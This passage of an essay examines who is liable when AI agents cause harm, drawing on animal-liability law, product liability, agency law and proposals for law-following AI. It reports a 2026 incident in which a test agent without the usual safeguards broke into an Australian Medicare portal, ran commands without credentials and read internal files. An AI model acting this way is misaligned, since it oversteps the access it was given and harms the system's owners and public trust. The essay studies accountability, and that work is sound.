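3. Introduce AI only where it does not stop the organisation from carrying out the law faithfully or from providing long-term stability.

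The last rule is partly meant to preserve a variety of moral outlooks. Officials with different outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes expose wrongdoing, and using a single system everywhere could weaken these checks.

Schmitz and Bryson are too confident about verification. They say that officials can always check a system whose inputs and outputs people can read, even if nobody understands its inner workings. For example, a clerk can see whether a program has correctly marked where two documents disagree. But she can't check thousands of pairs a day, and the doctor with 200 drafts has the same problem.

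Schmitz and Bryson recognise that an organisation can hold the wrong person responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system she could not really control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Schmitz and Bryson therefore require that the people who answer for an AI system have real discretion and something to lose. A doctor who signs drafts in a hurry has a lot to lose but little discretion, and the developer's engineers, who have a lot of discretion, may have little to lose. The requirement also improves on the idea of a vulnerability gap, because making people more vulnerable to blame would do no good if they had no power to change anything.

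### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then turned to a Medicare portal that researchers use for statistics, and found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

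The harm was slight. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The case is useful mainly as a test of who is responsible when an agent misbehaves without being told to.

Matthias's argument has little force here. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI foresaw this particular break-in, but the company chose to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the open internet, and Köhler's rules cover that sort of decision. The first statements were less clear, because their wording put the agent in the position of a wrongdoer. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But Albanese took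 his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the agent did not become an ethics sink.

OpenAI was very late to respond to its agent's breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the breach happened on 18 June, that OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and that the company took another 30 days, until 10 September, to tell the victim, the Australian government. It did so by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australians learned of the breach on 24 September.

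The delays have different causes. OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching back through billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour. The Australian government had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. After the discovery, people at OpenAI decided to stay silent for a month. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said this "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

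Kwon's appearance shows that holding people responsible can achieve some of what it is meant to. No one could have shamed the agent into reporting itself, but politicians could make a senior person travel from the United States to explain himself. The company also apologised publicly to Australians and said it would behave differently next time. It is harder to say whether Kwon was the right person to answer. He could speak for the company, but the Australian public has not heard from whoever decided to run the test without the usual safeguards.

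The whole process also depended on OpenAI's willingness to report itself. Treating a company harshly after it comes forward could lead others to keep quiet, as happened with Toyota's workers, but if the government is too gentle, they might conclude that a month's delay has no consequences. The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty would let the government punish silence more severely than the original mistake. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, a government taskforce is also examining whether the breach was a crime. That may be hard to prove if the offence requires intent, since OpenAI says nobody intended the breach.

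## Liability law for animals, products and AI agents

The dead woman's husband can claim compensation without showing that anyone committed a crime or intended her death. Bulls and boilers can kill people without deserving blame, and the law deals with them mostly by deciding in advance who will pay. A court doesn't need to establish what a bull understood, and a farmer who knows he will pay for any harm his bull does has a good reason to mend the fence.

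How strong a reason a hospital has to prevent harm by its AI agents depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it was careless, which roughly means that it skipped a precaution costing less than the harm the precaution would probably have prevented. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. If a new check costs £20,000 a year and prevents £50,000 of harm, the hospital should adopt it under either rule. The rules give different results if, after every sensible check, an agent still causes £400,000 of harm a year and saves the hospital only £300,000. Under negligence, a careful hospital pays nothing and keeps the agent. Under strict liability, it loses £100,000 a year and has a reason to stop using the agent. Strict liability, which English law applies to people who keep tigers, therefore makes people consider whether to have a dangerous thing at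 all.

### Tigers and horses

Section 2 of the *Animals Act 1971*, which covers England and Wales, makes keepers liable for damage done by animals of a dangerous species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of a tiger must pay for the damage it does, even if he took every precaution and sincerely thought it was tame. He has a few defences, such as that the victim was wholly at fault or voluntarily accepted the risk.

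For every other species, including horses and dogs, the victim normally has to prove three things:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
2. This was due to a characteristic that animals of the species don't normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew about the characteristic.

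A Court of Appeal judgment calls the drafting of these tests "grotesque". The leading case on them is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, something that was never identified terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They pushed over two fences and ran about a mile to a main road, where one hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge rejected his claim that the horses' owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had fenced the field badly, so they were not negligent.

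The Henleys could still be strictly liable, but any horse may bolt if frightened enough. The Lords had to decide whether behaviour that is normal for a species in the circumstances can satisfy the second test. They held by three votes to two that such behaviour can, because horses ignore obstacles like this only when they panic. The Henleys knew that about horses, so they had to pay.

Lord Nicholls saw arguments both for making people who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous bear the risk, and for expecting everyone to accept the ordinary risks of common animals. He thought that choice belonged to Parliament. His reading of the Act makes keepers liable for most dangerous behaviour but not for every injury. In a passage that the High Court quoted in *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), he imagines a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury will probably be severe,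 but the keeper may not be liable, because the danger comes from the cow's weight, which is a permanent characteristic of cows.

The decision affected people who had done nothing wrong. Estates Gazette reported that it could raise horse owners' insurance costs and would make them take even greater precautions against escapes. McNally and Mooney, in *Too little, too late*, confirm that premiums rose but argue that Parliament didn't need to change the Act because the courts already set high standards for claimants. According to Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* (2016), the government consulted on changes in 2009, but none followed.

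### The species of a language model

The Animals Act doesn't apply to software, and a similar law for AI would have to adapt its tests. The Act counts sub-species and varieties as species, which leaves a lot of room for argument about how to classify the medication agent. If it belongs to the species of language models, it is thoroughly domesticated, since people use such models every day and mostly come to no harm. If it belongs to the species of machines that order drugs without a doctor, it would count as a dangerous species, because it is new to the British Islands and its mistakes are likely to be severe.

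A tiger is dangerous wherever it lives, but the danger of a general-purpose model depends on what it is used for and allowed to do. The same model is harmless when it corrects spelling and dangerous when it can order insulin, so a law for AI would do better to classify uses and permissions than models. Parliament could also write rules for particular kinds of harm, as it did in the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dog that kills sheep usually has to pay even if the dog had never chased anything before. A similar rule could make hospitals strictly liable for drug orders that no person has read.

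Strict liability for medical AI might backfire, however, because hospitals generally pay for a doctor's mistake only if the doctor was negligent. Suppose again that doctors' bad orders kill twenty patients a year and that the agent's would kill five. If families can prove negligence in only four of the twenty deaths, the hospital pays for four deaths if it keeps the doctors and for five if it switches to the agent. Keeping the doctors would therefore save it money, even though fifteen more patients would die. Strict liability for tigers doesn't create this problem, because few people keep a tiger in place of something more dangerous. A legislature that wanted strict liability for medical AI would have to consider extending it to the human work that the AI replaces.

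### The keeper of a language model

Under the Act, a keeper is anyone who owns or possesses an animal, and an animal can have several keepers. In the case the High Court considered in 2022, a retired mare called Lowri got on to a main road at night and collided with a taxi, and a passenger suffered a severe brain injury. Lowri's owner accepted that she was a keeper, even though she paid a livery business to look after the mare.

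By the same reasoning, the developer that owns the medication agent's model would be a keeper. It is less clear whether the hospital would be one. The hospital decides what the agent may do, but the model may run on the developer's computers, or on those of a third company that rents them out and knows nothing about medicine. Possession is a good test for horses because the person who has the horse can usually control it. For AI, the test would have to be who can change the model, limit its permissions or switch it off, and these may be three different organisations.

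Two of the Act's smaller rules would carry over quite well to AI agents. If an animal no longer has an owner or anyone in possession of it, its last keeper remains responsible until someone else becomes its keeper. So an organisation that lost control of an agent could not escape liability by saying that the agent was no longer its own. Someone who takes in a stray only to stop it from doing damage doesn't become its keeper, so a company that trapped another company's runaway agent on its own servers wouldn't have to pay for what the agent had done.

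### What the keeper knew

The knowledge test would cause the most trouble, because its result depends on how broadly the characteristic is described. The medication agent disregarded the woman's allergy because a letter used unusual wording for it. The High Court explains that a keeper need only know that the species has the characteristic, so the hospital may be liable if it knew that language models in general misread unusual wording. Almost any fault would count as known if it were described that broadly. But if the characteristic is a tendency to overlook allergies in letters from other clinics, probably nobody at the hospital knew about it, and a fault described that narrowly would not be known until it had hurt someone.

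The test could also favour hospitals that avoid learning about their agents' mistakes. The pharmacist who keeps a file of the agent's mistakes is an employee in charge of the agent, so her file would help to prove what the hospital knew. A hospital that never tested its agent would have no such file. This matters less with dogs, because someone who lives with a bad-tempered dog will find out about its temper anyway. A better rule for AI would treat the hospital as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

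Even then, the keeper might not be liable for every error. If the agent gets one order in 200 wrong, with no pattern that anyone can find, the fault is present all the time, like the weight of the cow in Lord Nicholls's example, and his reading might exclude it. Patients would then find it hardest to claim for errors with no clear pattern, which are also the errors they can do least to protect themselves against.

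Deciding whether a patient had accepted the risk would also be difficult. The hospital could ask her to sign a form that mentions AI, but a patient in pain doesn't accept a risk as freely as someone who climbs into a tiger's cage. Under the Act, employees don't count as voluntarily accepting the risks of their jobs, and a law for AI could protect patients in the same way.

### Product liability

The husband could also sue the developer. Johnson and Verdicchio thought people should treat robots as unpredictable products. Under product liability, the developer would have to pay if a defect in the agent caused the death, and the husband would not have to show that the developer had been careless.

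A specification usually settles what counts as a defect in an infusion pump. It's harder to say when a medication agent is defective, because even a good one makes mistakes. A court could treat any order of penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy as a defect, which would come close to strict liability for mistakes. Or it could ask whether the agent as a whole was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Under that test, an agent that killed far fewer patients than doctors did might not be considered defective.

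The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers also remain responsible for updates they control, including safety updates they should have supplied but didn't. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. Products already on the market by that date stay under the old rules, which date from 1985.

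The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

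The directive leaves some victims without a claim. It covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but not a purely financial loss such as a missed discount. A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. It shouldn't protect a developer that merely failed to look for a fault, because it seems to require that nobody could have found it. Developers will still be tempted to use it whenever their agents make strange errors.

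The new directive does not cover a hospital that chose or used an agent carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend mostly on each country's own law.

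American courts have begun to consider whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the design was defective.

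### Careless selection, training and supervision

Agency law has long set rules for people who act through others. A principal is someone an agent acts for, such as a landlord who uses an estate agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) looks to this law for ideas about AI, though he doesn't propose applying it directly to software.

According to the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a principal is liable for an agent's harmful acts if she authorised or later approved them, and for harm caused by her own negligence in selecting, training, keeping or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, the hospital would be liable if it bought the medication agent without asking how well the agent read letters from other clinics, or kept using it after a series of near misses.

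This fits Wood's idea of a handler well, because it makes the hospital answerable for preparation as well as for the last decision. But it is a negligence rule, so a careful hospital would pay the husband nothing. The Restatement also limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

Two other parts of agency law could make things worse. A principal's liability for what an agent does often depends on how closely she controls it. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could avoid liability by failing to control their programs if courts applied this rule to AI. Agency law also expects more of agents with special skills. If courts held a specialised medical agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one, large developers might stop making medical agents and leave the work to smaller companies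 with less money for safety. Hospitals would probably still use the large developers' general-purpose models, which would carry a disclaimer.

Kolt would rather allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Under this approach, the developer would be mainly liable for the penicillin death, because it could retrain the model and can probably afford to pay. The hospital would pay more if it had given the agent incomplete records or ignored a warning. Making the agent pay would achieve nothing, and Oliver adds that a program designed to protect its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for.

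Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, compare AI agents with human agents "only by analogy". They use agency law to identify harms and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them. For example, a human assistant who has to get an urgent document to another city by morning may reasonably choose the most expensive courier, because an agent's authority includes what the agent reasonably believes the principal would accept. A doctor who tells the medication agent to control a patient's pain tonight also leaves much unspecified. The hospital can have the pharmacy's software reject any order above a certain dose, rather than leave a court to decide later what the agent could reasonably have believed.

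Desai and Riedl also point out that engineers have neglected the duty of loyalty in agency law, under which a human agent must not put other interests ahead of the principal's. They want developers to train this duty into AI agents. Without it, a medication agent might favour the products of a drug company that had paid its developer, even if every order it drafted was medically acceptable.

Their main worry is that lawyers will start to treat software as a person. Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could have a discount, which the airline refused to give him. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its agents said, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the argument and held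 the airline liable. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but the result is clearly right, because a win for the airline would have given every company a reason to replace its staff with chatbots.

Desai and Riedl mention another business that behaved better. When its AI tools quoted the wrong prices, the owner honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent further mistakes. A company that expects to pay for its software's errors has a good reason to do the same.

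American courts can also treat the company behind the software as the agent, which doesn't require treating the software as a person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a company whose software screened applications, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

### Risky agents without intentions

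Some legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Suppose the medication agent falsely writes in a patient's record that a nurse has been stealing morphine. If the nurse had to prove that whoever wrote this knew it was false, the hospital could reply that the agent doesn't know anything and that nobody else had seen the record.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in their 2024 essay "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" that the law should judge AI by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. The law could also presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Ayres and Balkin want to use these standards to decide which people are responsible for using the AI, and they think those people should not owe a lower duty of care just because they used an AI agent instead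 of a person.

Desai and Riedl object that this language attributes human capacities to software, though they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin say software has no intentions. Courts use similar fictions about companies without supposing that a company has a mind. The risk of taking the fiction literally is greater with a machine that talks, but the rule doesn't need the fiction, because a court can ask whether the hospital would have had to pay if a nurse had done the same thing.

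This would help the husband a lot. A nurse who ordered penicillin without taking account of the allergy would have been negligent, and the hospital would normally have had to pay for its employee's negligence. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the hospital couldn't avoid liability for the same order by giving the job to a machine. The approach is less helpful when the machine does something no person does, such as drafting 10,000 orders in an afternoon, because there is no reasonable nurse to compare it with.

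Applied to the penicillin death, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Who would pay the husband | What he would have to prove | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous species | The agent's keepers | That the order killed his wife | Using the agent only where it is worth the harm |
| Known characteristics | Keepers who knew of the fault | The fault and their knowledge of it | Fixing known faults, but also not looking for new ones |
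| Product liability | The developer | A defect that killed her | Safer design and prompt updates |
| Careless selection, training or supervision | Whoever was careless | Carelessness that led to her death | Testing and monitoring |
| Risky agents | Whoever used the agent in place of a person | That a careful person would not have made the order | Making the agent at least as careful as the staff it replaces |

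A country can adopt more than one of these. The husband could sue the developer over a defect and the hospital over careless supervision, which gives both a reason to be careful. It also gives each a reason to blame the other, so he may have to wait years for compensation.

### Agents that obey the law

Liability deters people by threatening them with legal consequences, which is hard to do in some cases involving AI agents. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people online to carry out small parts of it. These people may not know what they are involved in, and the user who started the agent may be anonymous or may have asked for something legal. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, but that won't help if nobody can find the user.

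In their 2025 article "Law-Following AI", Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, such as the criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They argue that the law can give AI agents duties without making them legal persons or giving them rights. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent has neither motive, so an employer who wants a crime committed may find an obedient agent more useful than a person.

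In effect, this is moral competence with the law as its standard. The law has some advantages over morality here, because legislatures make it in public, courts interpret it, and people who disagree about ethics can often agree on what it requires. In most countries, breaking into someone else's computer is a crime, so an agent that reliably followed the law would have stopped before it entered Australia's Medicare portal. The medication agent might refuse to help sedate a patient just for being noisy, because doing so could be unlawful restraint.

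But many legal duties are vague. A rule against unauthorised access is fairly definite, whereas a duty to take reasonable care depends on the kind of judgement that models make inconsistently when someone rewords a request. An agent that refused whenever a lawsuit was conceivable would be useless in a hospital. The law also permits some harmful things, including the bad protocol that slowly injures patients with weak kidneys. And when an agent designed to follow the law breaks it, someone will have to pay for the harm, so the proposal can only supplement liability.

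### When the threat of paying is too weak

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a small developer with £1 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the company would pay at most £1 million in damages, so its expected cost is only £10,000 a year. A precaution that cost £50,000 a year and halved the risk would prevent £500,000 of expected harm a year but save the company only £5,000, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

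The government could require developers to insure for the full amount. An insurer that might have to pay £100 million would want the precaution, or charge more without it. But insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. If 1,000 hospitals use copies of one model and a flaw in it affects them all, the insurer could receive 1,000 sets of claims in a week and go bankrupt too.

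Some harm, like the wife's death, is also too serious to leave to compensation, even if the husband gets a large payment. So in Britain, besides being strictly liable, a private owner of a tiger must have liability insurance and a licence from the local council under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. The council can refuse the licence on grounds of public safety. The most dangerous AI agents probably need similar rules, including an inspection before anyone uses them.

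Even a rich defendant pays only if the victim can prove what caused the harm. In the Lowri case, the passenger's lawyers said the mare had panicked, while the owner's said she had probably wandered out through a gap in the fence. The mare was dead, and the claim depended on what she had been feeling in the middle of the night. An AI agent is easier to investigate in one way because, as Kolt points out, its developer can make it record everything it does. But the company being sued may hold the records, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to the order.

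Records don't help much when the agent makes a common injury slightly more common. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 patients suffered kidney damage before the hospital adopted the agent, and 25 do now. The agent causes five of the 25 injuries, but nobody can tell which five. For each patient, the chance that the agent caused the injury is 5 in 25, or 20 per cent, and an English court normally requires more than 50 per cent. All 25 patients lose, and the hospital pays nothing. If the agent were much worse and 50 patients suffered the injury, the chance for each would be 30 in 50, or 60 per cent. All 50 could then win, and the hospital would pay for 20 injuries the agent had not caused. A court could instead award each of the original 25 patients a fifth of her loss. The hospital would then pay about the right amount in total, but five patients would get too little and the other 20 would get money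 for an injury they would have had anyway.
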